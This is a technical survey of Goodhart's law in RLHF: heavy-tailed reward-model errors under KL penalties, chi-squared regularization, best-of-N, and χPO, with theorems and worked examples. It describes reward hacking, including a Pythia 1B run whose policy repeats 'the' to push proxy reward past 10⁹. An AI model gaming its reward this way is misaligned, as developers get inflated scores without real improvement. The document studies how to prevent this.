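The idea began with a simpler model of optimization in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas, 2023), which draws outcomes at random and keeps only those whose proxy score passes a threshold. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. A technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proved the results that later became Theorems 5 and 6 of the paper, both of which assume that the error and true reward are independent.

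Under Theorem 5, average true reward eventually returns to where it started as the proxy score threshold for selection rises. This holds if true reward has a finite mean, the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed), and the error's tail is heavier than that of true reward by more than a factor of t. If the error's tail is instead lighter than every exponential and decays without large jumps, Theorem 6 shows that average true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided true reward has a finite mean and no upper limit.

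Intuitively, a very large sum of heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one very large term, while a large sum of light-tailed quantities usually comes from several moderately large ones. For two independent quantities with densities proportional to e^(−√x) that sum to 100, a split of 100 and 0 has about 60 times the density of a split of 50 and 50. For two independent standard normal quantities that sum to 10, the even split has e²⁵ times the density of a split of 10 and 0. When tails behave like e^(−x^k), the pattern changes at k = 1, which is again the exponential distribution.

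When errors are heavy-tailed, a high reward threshold barely favours a good response over a mediocre one. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and the error has an x⁻² tail. A response with a true reward of 3 needs an error of at least 997 to pass, and one with a true reward of 0 needs at least 1,000, so the better response is only 0.6% more likely to pass. With standard normal errors and a threshold of 10, it is more than 10¹¹ times as likely to pass.

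The proof of Theorem 5 turns this into a limit by dividing the true rewards into four regions. For moderate true rewards, the error's tail is so flat that selection hardly changes their relative frequencies. Very negative true rewards contribute little because they are rare. Cases where true reward and error are both fairly large contribute little because extreme sums seldom arise that way. True rewards near the threshold are too rare to matter because true reward has the lighter tail.

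Selecting the top fraction α of responses gives a policy with a KL of exactly ln(1/α) nats. Theorem 5 therefore covers budgets that grow without limit, and Theorem 1 covers budgets that shrink to zero. Selection can help considerably at budgets in between. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling with up to 65,536 samples. True reward had a standard deviation of 2, and the error in most cases had a standard deviation of 1. With normal errors, true reward rose throughout. With lognormal or Student t errors, it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples (about 4 to 6 nats by the usual formula) in five of six combinations, and much later in the sixth. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, true reward never rose appreciably.

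El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They studied the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options, and called Goodhart's law "weak" when further selection is useless and "strong" when it is harmful. When the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential, the average goal value rises to a plateau as selection tightens. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls back to its starting value, which matches Theorem 5.

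For the power-law case, they suggest that selection can become harmful once the selected fraction falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. Even at ρ = 0.99, this means stopping at the top 14%, or about 2 nats. But the rule depends heavily on the goal being bounded. When they gave the goal a power-law tail lighter than the error's, harm began only around the top one in four million, or 15 nats.

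Their paper came out in October 2024, after the forum posts and three months after Kwa and colleagues' paper, but it claims the first mathematical link between Goodhart's law and the tail of the error. According to a footnote, Google's internal review had stalled the paper while one author worked there, because it mentioned YouTube. The publication dates alone therefore don't show who had the idea first.

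### When errors depend on true reward

The independence assumption drew the most criticism on the forum. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that proxies usually fail because they behave differently in unfamiliar situations, not because of random noise. For example, a capable judge can normally assess a research proposal, but not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Thomas and Kwa agreed that the assumption was strong, and the later KL result does not rely on it.

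If the selection model doesn't assume that the error is independent of the goal, selection can make the goal worse instead of just failing to improve it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its upper tail is slightly heavier where the goal is worse. As selection becomes stricter, more and more of the selected options come from the level with the heaviest tail, and the average goal goes to minus infinity.

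Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give an example that is easier to calculate. The goal is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the error has a power-law tail but tends to be large when the goal is small. As the selection threshold on the proxy rises, the average goal falls towards zero, its minimum. They stress that it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

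That comparison is misleading, because a lighter tail also makes any given threshold harder to pass. In their formulas, the average goal among the top fraction α is approximately α for any power law. Selecting the top 1% therefore leaves an average goal of about 0.01 and uses 4.6 nats of KL, regardless of the power law. The damage depends on how the error and the goal are linked, and the exact weight of the tail makes no difference for equal amounts of selection.

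### Whether training would find these policies

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that bad policies exist within any KL budget, but not that training leads to one, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They describe these policies as one of many families with high proxy reward, and think penalized training would more likely increase both proxy reward and KL, perhaps along with true reward.

The same construction can also be applied to a good policy. If error and true reward are independent, a policy could use nearly all of its KL budget to improve true reward and the tiny remainder to make extreme errors more likely. It would then have an enormous proxy reward and almost the largest true gain that the budget permits. Under heavy-tailed errors, a very high average proxy reward therefore doesn't distinguish this policy from one that doesn't improve true reward.

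Kwa and colleagues nevertheless expect training under a capped KL to end near the worthless policy. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how severe each exploit is. Once KL reaches the cap, the model can still raise proxy reward by making exploits more severe, but it must then exploit less often or lower quality. When exploits supply most of the proxy reward, lowering quality loses much less of it than exploiting less often.

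The x⁻² example allows a rough check. At t = 10⁴, each exploit adds about 20,000 points, and making exploits more frequent adds 11.5 nats of KL per unit of probability, so the policy gains about 1,700 points per nat. If quality is independent of exploits and normal with standard deviation 1, then once quality has risen by q, further improvement adds 1/q points per nat. The two rates are equal at q ≈ 0.0006, so the best policy with exploits of this severity improves quality very little. This supports the argument as a description of the optimum, but it doesn't show whether gradient training can reach that optimum.

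A second scenario in the paper gives a firmer result. Suppose developers apply a function with an upper limit, such as a sigmoid, to the average proxy reward and then subtract the KL. (The paper prints a plus sign before the KL, but the argument requires a minus.) Heavy tails let a policy approach the upper limit with almost no KL, so every nearly optimal policy has a KL near zero and practically no gain in true reward.

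The difficulty for both scenarios is that a policy learns from responses it has sampled. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* argued that extreme responses would have to turn up during training, where their large scores would be trivial to catch as outliers. Kwa accepted the criticism as fair and revised a claim that detection could be impossible, changing the wording to "difficult". He still worried about future training methods that optimize better, perhaps exploiting rewards in situations the model never met in training, or that hide the rewards from human view.

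The commenter's point is strong for isolated exploits. Under the reference policy, a score above 10⁴ appears once in 100 million responses in the x⁻² example, and a score above 10⁶ once in a trillion. The exploits that require the least KL are therefore the hardest to discover. An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the same difficulty. A selector picks the largest of n heavy-tailed values with probability proportional to 1/ln n, and otherwise picks at random. As n grows, the information used by the selection stays bounded. The expected value grows without limit, but only as a power of ln n. If the tail is e^(−√x), doubling the gain requires squaring the number of samples.

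Exploits are much easier to find when small steps towards them already increase the reward. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with a reward model standing in for true reward and an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5 and did not clip rewards. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more often than usual. Later, completions used it a very large number of times, and proxy reward passed 10⁹.

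This run shows that ordinary training can exploit a heavy-tailed error until the policy produces text dominated by "the". It is weaker evidence about small KL budgets. Such text is so improbable under the reference policy that a budget of 0.5 nats per response would permit it only rarely, so either the target applied to something smaller than a whole response or the run exceeded it. Kwa and colleagues caution that the outcome depends on hyperparameters.

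Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a stronger reward model as the gold standard. They made the proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising its absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, but the eighth power turns a score of 3 into 6,561. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, gold reward rose at first, then collapsed as the policy moved further from the reference, while proxy reward generally kept rising. Since the ranking was unchanged, the decline came from the extra weight on extreme scores. It occurred as divergence increased, so it is not an instance of the vanishing-KL failure in Theorem 1.

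### What "catastrophic" means here

In Corollary 1, true reward returns to the reference policy's level rather than collapsing. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* thought the name was misleading, since being as bad as before is "where we started from". An AI company might read the theorem as proof that optimization does no harm in the worst case.

The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network completely loses one skill while learning another. Under independence, selection can't push true reward below its starting level, because a higher true reward never makes a response less likely to pass. The reply was also that the starting level may itself be bad. If alignment training adds nothing, a company's model ends up no better aligned than it began, which could be dangerous if the model is very capable.

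For a small KL budget, the commenter's reading is closer to the mathematics, because the bound on how much true reward the policy can lose relative to the reference still holds when true reward has a light lower tail.

### Bounded rewards and their cost

The most direct remedy is to bound the reward. If developers clip each response's score to between 0 and 10, a policy at 0.0105 nats can raise average proxy reward by at most 0.72, however heavy the original tail was. The clipping has to apply to each response, because applying a bounded function to the average, as in the sigmoid scenario, still leaves an incentive to produce extreme scores.

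Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping can misstate the goal. In their stock-trading example, an agent with clipped rewards has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. A transformation that keeps every distinction between rewards can misstate the goal too. Taking the logarithm of a score with an x⁻² tail makes the tail exponential, and an optimum then exists for β above ½. But an agent maximizing the expected logarithm would prefer a certain score of 100 to a gamble that gives a score of a million with 1% probability and 1 otherwise, although the gamble's expected score is about 100 times as high.

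How much information clipping discards depends on where the reward comes from. In Atari games, researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. Clipping probably also discards little from a reward model trained on human comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores 10 points higher than another is already expected to win 99.995% of comparisons, so scores in the thousands add almost no information about human preferences. Clipping removes the influence of these extreme scores, but it doesn't correct the error when the reward model wrongly scores a response at the upper limit.

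The other remedy in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* is to limit the density ratio and leave the reward unchanged. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers do this by sampling at random from a top fraction of the reference policy's responses. If no response becomes more than B times as likely as under the reference policy, the average of the positive errors can grow by at most a factor of B, however heavy their tail. The policy that gained 20 points with a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats made its extreme responses 100,000 times as likely.

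## The case that chi-squared regularization tracks reward-model error better

Limiting the density ratio is also useful when the true and proxy rewards both lie between 0 and 1, which rules out heavy tails. The reward model can still be badly wrong about responses that are rare in its training data, and Huang and colleagues argue that KL underestimates the risk of making those responses common.

Suppose developers estimate the reward of one response by averaging noisy ratings. If the reference policy gives that response with probability p, it appears about mp times in m samples, and the error of the average is roughly 1/√(mp) times the noise in one rating. A policy that always gives this response has a coverage coefficient C of 1/p, so the error is proportional to √(C/m). The policy's KL from the reference policy is ln(1/p). If p falls from 1% to 0.01%, the KL doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 nats,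 but the developers need 100 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

### The change-of-measure inequality

The general version takes two steps. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. The trained policy's average error is the reference policy's average of the error weighted by the density ratio. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

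E_π|r̂ − r*| = E_ref[ratio · |r̂ − r*|] ≤ √(E_ref[ratio²]) · √(E_ref[(r̂ − r*)²]) = √(C·ε²).

The last step holds because the squared ratio averaged over the reference policy equals the ratio averaged over the trained policy, which is C = 1 + χ². Huang and colleagues state the inequality for differences in reward, because preference data provide information only about those differences.

For a reward model with ε = 0.05, the average error is at most 0.054 after the earlier change from 50% to 70%. It can reach 0.50 after the one-in-a-million response is raised to 1%, although the two changes have practically the same KL.

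For a given ε, the factor √C cannot be made smaller, because the two sides are equal when the error is proportional to the density ratio. In that case, training has multiplied each response's probability by a factor proportional to how much r̂ overrates it. Real errors will rarely be exactly proportional to the density ratio, but optimizing against r̂ does tend to bring them closer to it.

The inequality explains why a χ² penalty acts as pessimism, the principle of marking down an estimate by its uncertainty. Let π̂ maximize E_π[r̂] − (β/2)·χ², let Ĉ be its coverage coefficient, and compare it with any other policy π′ that has coefficient C′. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π′ on the penalized objective, the proxy reward of π′ exceeds that of π̂ by at most (β/2)(C′ − Ĉ). Adding the possible reward error of each policy gives

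J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ ε√C′ + (β/2)·C′ + [ε√Ĉ − (β/2)·Ĉ].

The bracket contains everything that depends on the trained policy. It is never more than ε²/(2β), however far the policy has moved, because the penalty grows faster in Ĉ than the possible error does. Choosing β = ε/√C′ then gives

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ 2·√(C′·ε²).

This is a regret bound, the third kind of guarantee. It depends only on how well the data cover π′, a property called single-policy concentrability. It also limits loss against the reference policy, for which C′ = 1. Setting β = ε keeps that loss below 2ε.

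With a KL penalty, β·KL replaces the χ² terms, and the bracket becomes ε√Ĉ − β·KL, which can be large because Ĉ can be enormous when the KL is small. Without a further argument, the guarantee then depends on the worst-covered policy that training might produce. The earlier KL bound for bounded errors still applies.

### Four possible responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single prompt and four possible responses, which I will call decent, rare good, rare bad and common bad.

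The developers know that the true reward is one of two functions that differ only in which rare response is good. The reference policy produces each rare response with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the training data.

With n = 10, the data contain 20 sampled responses, and there is a 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% chance that they include neither rare response. Both candidate functions then fit the data equally well. Suppose training selects the wrong one, which gives the rare bad response a score of 1 and the rare good one a score of 0.

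The KL policy is the exponentially tilted policy π_β. The exact solution for the penalty (β/2)·χ² is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r̂(x,y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.1, this condition is 0.5(0.5 − λ) + 0.05(1 − λ) = 0.1, which gives λ ≈ 0.364. The density ratios are then 1.36 for the decent response, 6.36 for the rare bad one and zero for the other two.

| | Decent | Rare good | Rare bad | Common bad | Average true reward |
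|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Proxy reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Reference policy | 50% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 0.30 |
| KL, β = 0.1 | 6.3% | 0.004% | 93.7% | 0.03% | 0.03 |
| χ², β = 0.1 | 68.2% | 0% | 31.8% | 0% | 0.34 |
| KL, best β (0.56) | 62.0% | 2.5% | 15.2% | 20.2% | 0.34 |
| χ², best β (0.30) | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0.42 |

Although no method could learn from these data which rare response is good, always giving the decent response, which makes up half the data, would earn 0.5. At β = 0.1, the KL policy moves nearly all of the decent response's probability to a response that never appears in the data. Both kinds of response in the data become less likely. Huang and colleagues connect this pattern to reports that preference training lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected answers.

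The same β can regularize more strongly under one penalty than the other, so the tuned rows are the fairer comparison, although their β was chosen using the true reward, which developers could not do in practice. The χ² policy still does better, because its density ratios grow linearly with proxy reward rather than exponentially, as they do under KL. The common bad response has a proxy reward of 0, the decent one 0.5 and the rare bad one 1. Under KL, if the decent response gains a factor of 10 relative to the common bad one, the rare bad one gains a factor of 100. Under χ², equal steps in proxy reward add equal amounts to the density ratio (except where it is held at zero), so the policy can drop the common bad response without making the rare bad one dominant.

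The example covers only the case where the reward model is wrong. If the tie is instead broken correctly, the KL policy at β = 0.1 earns 0.97 and the χ² policy only 0.66. So at that β, KL earns more on average whenever the reward model identifies the good rare response more than half the time. The argument for χ² here is that it avoids a bad outcome, and someone who cares only about the average over many possible datasets could reasonably prefer KL in this problem.

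### A lower bound for KL

Tuning β removes much of the KL policy's regret in the four-response problem as n grows and the rare responses become rarer. With β near 1/ln n, the KL policy's regret against always giving the decent response shrinks roughly like 1/√n, while the tuned χ² policy's regret shrinks like 1/n. At n = 1,000, the regret is about 0.030 for KL and 0.001 for χ².

To rule out this escape, Huang and colleagues add a second, easier prompt. Half of the reference policy's responses to it have a small true reward of ln 2/(2 ln n), the rest have none, and the reward model is correct about all of them. A single β now has to serve both prompts:

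- If β is at most 1/(2 ln n), the KL policy overoptimizes on the four-response prompt, and its overall regret is at least 1/16.
- If β is larger, the policy is too timid on the easy prompt. It raises the odds of the better response from 1:1 to at most 2:1, and its regret is at least ln 2/(16 ln n).

Both statements hold with probability at least 0.06 over the training data. The comparison policy always gives the decent or slightly better response, and it is very well covered because its density ratio never exceeds 2. A χ² penalty with β proportional to 1/√n has regret of order 1/√n against the same policy.

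The constant in the KL bound is small, so at n = 1,000 the bound guarantees a regret of only 0.006, which would hardly matter in practice. The rate matters more, because halving the bound requires squaring the amount of data. The construction also depends on using one β for every prompt, as standard training does. It would not apply to a coefficient tuned separately for each prompt, but developers would need to know where the reward model was unreliable to tune it that way.

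### When the reward model is given

In these examples, the reward model's errors come from how the developers trained it. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) instead take the reward model as given. They fix one prompt and assume the reward model has mean squared error ε² on the reference policy's responses. An algorithm can sample responses from the reference policy and look up each one's probability and proxy reward, and must then choose a response. The true and proxy rewards both lie between 0 and R.

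They first prove a limit for every possible algorithm. For any reference policy, and any C between 16 and the largest coverage coefficient a policy can have, there are a true reward, a proxy reward with error at most ε and a comparison policy with coefficient at most C such that the algorithm's regret is at least

¼·√(C·ε²).

A simple example shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose two separate sets of responses each have reference probability 1/C, and the proxy reward is zero everywhere. The true reward is ε√C on one of the two sets and zero on all other responses. The root-mean-square error is exactly ε whichever set is rewarded. An algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases, so in at least one of them it chooses from the rewarded set no more than half the time. A policy that always chose from that set would have a coverage coefficient of C and would earn at least ½·ε√C more than the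 algorithm does.

The χ² bound derived above, 2√(C·ε²), is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible. The limit also means that no regularizer can guarantee much against comparison policies far from the reference policy. Since Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, C is at least e^KL. A comparison policy 2 nats away has C of at least 7.4, and one 10 nats away has C of at least 22,000, so √C is at least 148. With rewards between 0 and 1, the χ² bound for the second policy exceeds the largest possible reward gap unless ε is below about 0.003.

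### Why best-of-N gets worse

Best-of-N sampling can't select a response more often than that response appears among the N draws, so no density ratio exceeds N. C is therefore at most N, and the average reward error is at most √(N·ε²). If no two responses have the same proxy reward and each is individually rare, C is close to N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2.

| N | KL (nats) | C | Largest average error |
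|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 1.2ε |
| 20 | 2.0 | 10 | 3.2ε |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 500 | 22ε |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 30,000 | 173ε |

From N = 1,000 to N = 60,000 the KL less than doubles, but the largest possible average error grows almost eightfold.

Drawing too few samples is costly too, because the set may contain nothing as good as the comparison policy's responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* bounds the regret, up to a constant factor, by

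R·C·ln(R/ε)/N + √(N·ε²),

where C belongs to the comparison policy. The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. At the best N their sum is of order (R·C·ε²·ln(R/ε))^(1/3), which is worse than √(C·ε²) when errors are small. The paper also proves that this is a real weakness of the method. Even when C is close to constant, there are problems where best-of-N has regret of order ε^(2/3) or more for every N, ignoring logarithms. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large.

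In the four-response example, best-of-N scores 0.39 at N = 3, which beats the tuned KL policy. Its score falls to the reference policy's 0.30 at N = 10 and to 0.04 at N = 50, by which point the sample nearly always includes the rare bad response.

Best-of-N does much better if the comparison policy has a small maximum density ratio, C_∞. Setting N ≈ C_∞·ln(R/ε) then gives regret of order √(C_∞·ε²·ln(R/ε)), close to the best possible rate. On problems with right and wrong answers, if the reference policy is right with probability p, the policy that samples only its right answers has a density ratio of 1/p on each of them, so C and C_∞ are equal. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect chi-squared regularization to do much better on such tasks than best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

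### Sampling with a χ² penalty

The authors' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples approximately from the χ² solution, π_ref·max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β), without training a new model. It works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and choose λ so that the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) over them is 1.
2. Draw new responses one at a time, up to N of them. Accept each with probability max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) divided by M, where M = (R − λ)/β is the largest value the numerator can take.
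3. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, return one more draw from the reference policy.

In the four-response example with β = 0.1, M is 6.36. The algorithm always accepts the rare bad response, accepts the decent one 21% of the time and never accepts the others. It needs 6.4 draws on average. Increasing N makes λ more accurate and makes the algorithm less likely to end without accepting a response, but it doesn't change the policy that the algorithm approaches, which has a true reward of 0.34. Best-of-N uses N both to search and to limit the search, whereas this algorithm uses β to limit it.

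*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that the regret is at most of order √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β when N is at least about R/β times a logarithmic factor. With β = ε/√C, this matches the lower limit up to a constant, and the required N is about R√C/ε. The paper shows that the dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable, because with fewer than about 1/ε samples, there are problems where any algorithm's regret is at least of order 1/N. Performance can still fall as N grows if it starts out better than the guarantee, but not below the guarantee.

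Rejection sampling would need far more draws for the KL policy than for the χ² policy, because the number of draws grows with the density ratio. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that ratio is at most 11 for the χ² policy but can approach e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 for the KL policy.

Choosing β is harder because the ideal value depends on ε and C, which developers don't know. If they can estimate ε but not C, setting β = ε gives a bound of ε√C + ½εC + ½ε against every policy at once. The bound is tight for policies near the reference and loose for distant ones.

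Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that the method is too conservative in practice because it penalizes all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Block is an author of both papers. The penalty doesn't make this distinction because the inequality uses a single number, ε, for the reward model's accuracy. If the reward model generalizes well to some rare responses, the χ² penalty gives up real gains on them. Yu and colleagues instead subtract a separate uncertainty estimate from each response's score.

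### Fast rates for the KL-regularized objective

Another line of research reaches a much more favourable view of KL. It treats RLHF as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a context (the prompt), picks one action (the response) and receives a reward. It judges a policy by the regularized objective with the true reward,

G(π) = J(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved that the data needed to get within a small distance s of the best possible G grow like 1/s. Guarantees for true reward alone generally need data growing like 1/s². For s = 0.01, 1/s is 100 and 1/s² is 10,000.

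The faster rate follows from the identity that produced the tilted policy. When the true reward replaces the proxy in that identity, a policy's shortfall in G is exactly β times its KL divergence from the ideal policy, which tilts the reference by exp(r*/β). If the learned policy tilts by exp(r̂/β) instead, and the reward errors are small compared with β, that divergence is about the variance of the reward error divided by 2β². The shortfall is therefore about variance/(2β), which is quadratic in the error. Reward errors typically shrink like 1/√n, so the shortfall shrinks like 1/n.

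That first analysis required the data to cover every response well. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) requires coverage only of the ideal policy, but its algorithm subtracts an uncertainty term from each estimated reward before tilting. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the same rate for forward KL, which averages the log ratio over the reference policy's responses.

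*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) then dropped the uncertainty term. It fits a reward model and tilts the reference policy by it directly, as ordinary RLHF does. The proof uses the fact that, when rewards are between 0 and 1, the tilted policy's density ratios always lie between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β). This seems to imply that plain KL regularization already provides enough protection.

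The cost is in the constant. If the comparisons follow the reference policy's distribution, the number that Wu and colleagues require is

(6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · L/s,

where L is the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions divided by the allowed failure probability. At β = 1 the factor in front of L/s is about 120. At β = 0.1 it is about 80 billion.

This is also why the result doesn't contradict the lower bound for KL. The two use different measures of success, and converting one to the other adds a term. For any comparison policy π′,

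J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ [best G − G(π̂)] + β·KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

A fast rate makes the bracket small, but the last term stays the same however much data there is. Reducing it requires a smaller β, and the data requirement grows exponentially in 1/β. With n comparisons, β can shrink only about as fast as 1/ln n before the bracket becomes large. The resulting bound on true regret is of order 1/ln n, the same order as the lower bound that Huang and colleagues prove. So KL-regularized training does eventually match a well-covered policy, but extremely slowly in the worst case.

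For a comparison policy whose density ratio is at most 2, the last term can be as large as β·ln 2. Reducing it to 0.05 requires β ≈ 0.07, which makes e^(2/β) about 10¹². The χ² bound of 2√(C·ε²) reaches 0.05 when ε is about 0.018. If ε falls like 1/√n, that requires on the order of 3,000 comparisons, times constants that depend on the problem.

χ² has an advantage even when performance is measured on the regularized objectives. Zhao and colleagues (2025) show that, in the worst case, the data needed for the KL objective must grow in proportion to the ideal policy's largest density ratio. For the χ² objective, they obtain the fast rate with no coverage condition. With the penalty (β/2)·χ², the shortfall is at most ε²/(2β), where ε is the error on the reference policy's responses. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, the shortfall is 0.94 for the KL policy and 0.32 for the χ² policy, each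 measured on its own objective.

Whether G is the right measure depends on why the penalty is there. Developers may value closeness to the reference for its own sake, perhaps because it preserves fluency or variety, and then G includes something they want. But if the penalty is only a guard against reward error, a policy scores higher on G for caution that has no value in itself. With a very large β, the learned and ideal policies both stay almost at the reference, so the shortfall in G is tiny even though the model has hardly improved.

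All these coverage limits assume that developers collect no new data. In their 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues also analysed a two-stage method that fits a reward model to responses from the reference policy, then collects new feedback on responses from the policy tilted by that model and refits the reward model. The coverage requirement then adds a fixed amount to the data needed instead of multiplying it, so it hardly matters once the target accuracy is high enough.

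## Chi-squared preference optimization and its guarantee

The χ² methods described so far need a reward model. Huang and colleagues also built the penalty into χ²-preference optimization (χPO), which trains directly on preference pairs. They prove a regret bound for χPO that depends on the number of pairs and on how well the data cover the policy χPO is compared against.

### From DPO to χPO

χPO modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a way to skip the reward model. DPO runs the formula for the tilted policy backwards. If π is the best policy for a reward r under a KL penalty, then π = π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, and solving for the reward gives

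r(x,y) = β · ln w + β · ln Z(x),

where w is the density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Every policy therefore has an implicit reward for which it is the KL optimum. Z(x) is hard to compute, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Writing w₊ for the ratio of the preferred response and w₋ for that of the rejected one, DPO minimizes the sum over all pairs of

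−ln σ(β · ln w₊ − β · ln w₋).

The same algebra works for some other penalties. Suppose the penalty is β times the reference policy's average of f(w), for a convex function f. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the penalized objective, so r − β·f′(w) is the same for every response with positive probability. For these responses, the reward is therefore β·f′(w) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

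For the penalty (β/2)·χ², f(w) is ½(w − 1)² and f′(w) is w − 1. The best χ² policy gives zero probability to every response whose reward falls below a cutoff. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, the cutoff was 0.364, so responses with rewards of 0.3 and 0 would both have zero probability. Their rewards can't be recovered from the policy, and a loss built on this formula would be wrong for any pair that contains such a response.

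Huang and colleagues fix this by adding a KL penalty with the same coefficient. The function f becomes ½(w − 1)² + w·ln w, and its derivative is

φ(w) = w + ln w.

As w approaches zero, φ(w) goes to minus infinity, so no response with a finite reward loses all its probability. Since φ also increases steadily and takes every real value, the policy determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. The χPO loss for a pair is

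−ln σ(clip[β · φ(w₊) − β · φ(w₋)]),

where the clipping keeps the difference between −2R and 2R, and R is the largest possible true reward. Apart from the clipping, a programmer only has to replace ln w with w + ln w in the DPO loss. The KL term is there to make the rewriting possible, and the χ² term provides the protection. Huang and colleagues show that φ(w) = w + γ·ln w gives nearly the same guarantee for any γ between 0 and 1, as long as it isn't zero.

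### The effect on one preference pair

Suppose β = 0.1 and people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. DPO reproduces that rate when ln w₊ − ln w₋ = 10. If the rejected response keeps its reference probability, the preferred one has to become e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely. Under χPO, φ(w₊) has to exceed φ(1) = 1 by 10, so w₊ + ln w₊ = 11 and the preferred response has to become about 8.8 times as likely.

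The two losses differ much less in how they lower probabilities, because the added term w is negligible when w is small. If the preferred response keeps its reference probability instead, DPO makes the rejected one 22,000 times less likely and χPO makes it about 8,100 times less likely. χPO therefore mainly limits how likely a response can become, and it is increases in probability that expose a policy to large reward errors.

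The gradient shows the same difference. Raising the preferred response's probability by 1% widens the DPO margin by about 0.001, whatever the current ratio. It widens the χPO margin by 0.001 × (1 + w₊), which is 0.002 at w₊ = 1 and about 10 at w₊ = 10,000. A χPO model reaches the margin that fits the data after a much smaller change in probability, and the incentive to go further then disappears.

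If rewards lie between 0 and R, the mixed penalty keeps every density ratio at or below 1 + R/β, whereas a KL penalty allows ratios up to exp(R/β). The bound holds because both policies' probabilities sum to one, so some response must have a ratio of at most 1, and for that response φ is at most 1. No other response's φ can be higher by more than R/β, which limits every ratio to 1 + R/β.

The table shows the effect of both penalties on a response that the reference policy gives one time in a million and whose learned reward is 1 point higher than that of every other response.

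| β | Share of responses, KL | Share of responses, χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 1.6 in a million |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 8.8 in a million |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 18 in a million |
| 0.01 | Practically all | 96 in a million |

χPO protects less when the overrated response is more likely under the reference policy. In the four-response example, that response has a reference probability of 5%. At β = 0.1, χPO raises the probability to 26%, compared with 94% under KL.

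The limit can be too strict for long responses. Huang and colleagues regard β = 0.05 as a standard setting for DPO. With R = 1, this β limits the density ratio under χPO to 21, or about 3 nats for the whole response. Over 200 tokens, that allows each token's probability to rise by only about 1.5% on average.

Huang and colleagues found in their experiments that large ratios could make training unstable, so in five of the six settings they replaced w in the link function with its fourth root. The same argument then allows ratios up to 21⁴ ≈ 194,000. The divergence in this version is stronger than KL but weaker than χ². They expect a similar guarantee for it, with a slower rate, but don't write out the proof, so their theorem covers only one of the six settings.

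### The guarantee

Theorem 3.1 concerns n comparisons in which both responses come from the reference policy and people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R. It makes two further assumptions about the policy class Π, the set of all policies that the network can represent:

- **Realizability.** Π contains the policy that would be best under the mixed penalty if the true reward were known.
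- **Bounded implicit rewards.** For every policy in Π and any two responses to a prompt, the values of β·φ(w) differ by at most V.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy π̂ satisfies the following for every comparison policy π′ at once, up to a constant factor:

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_n·√C′ + β·C′ + ε_n²/β, where ε_n = V · e^(2R) · √(ln(|Π|/δ)/n).

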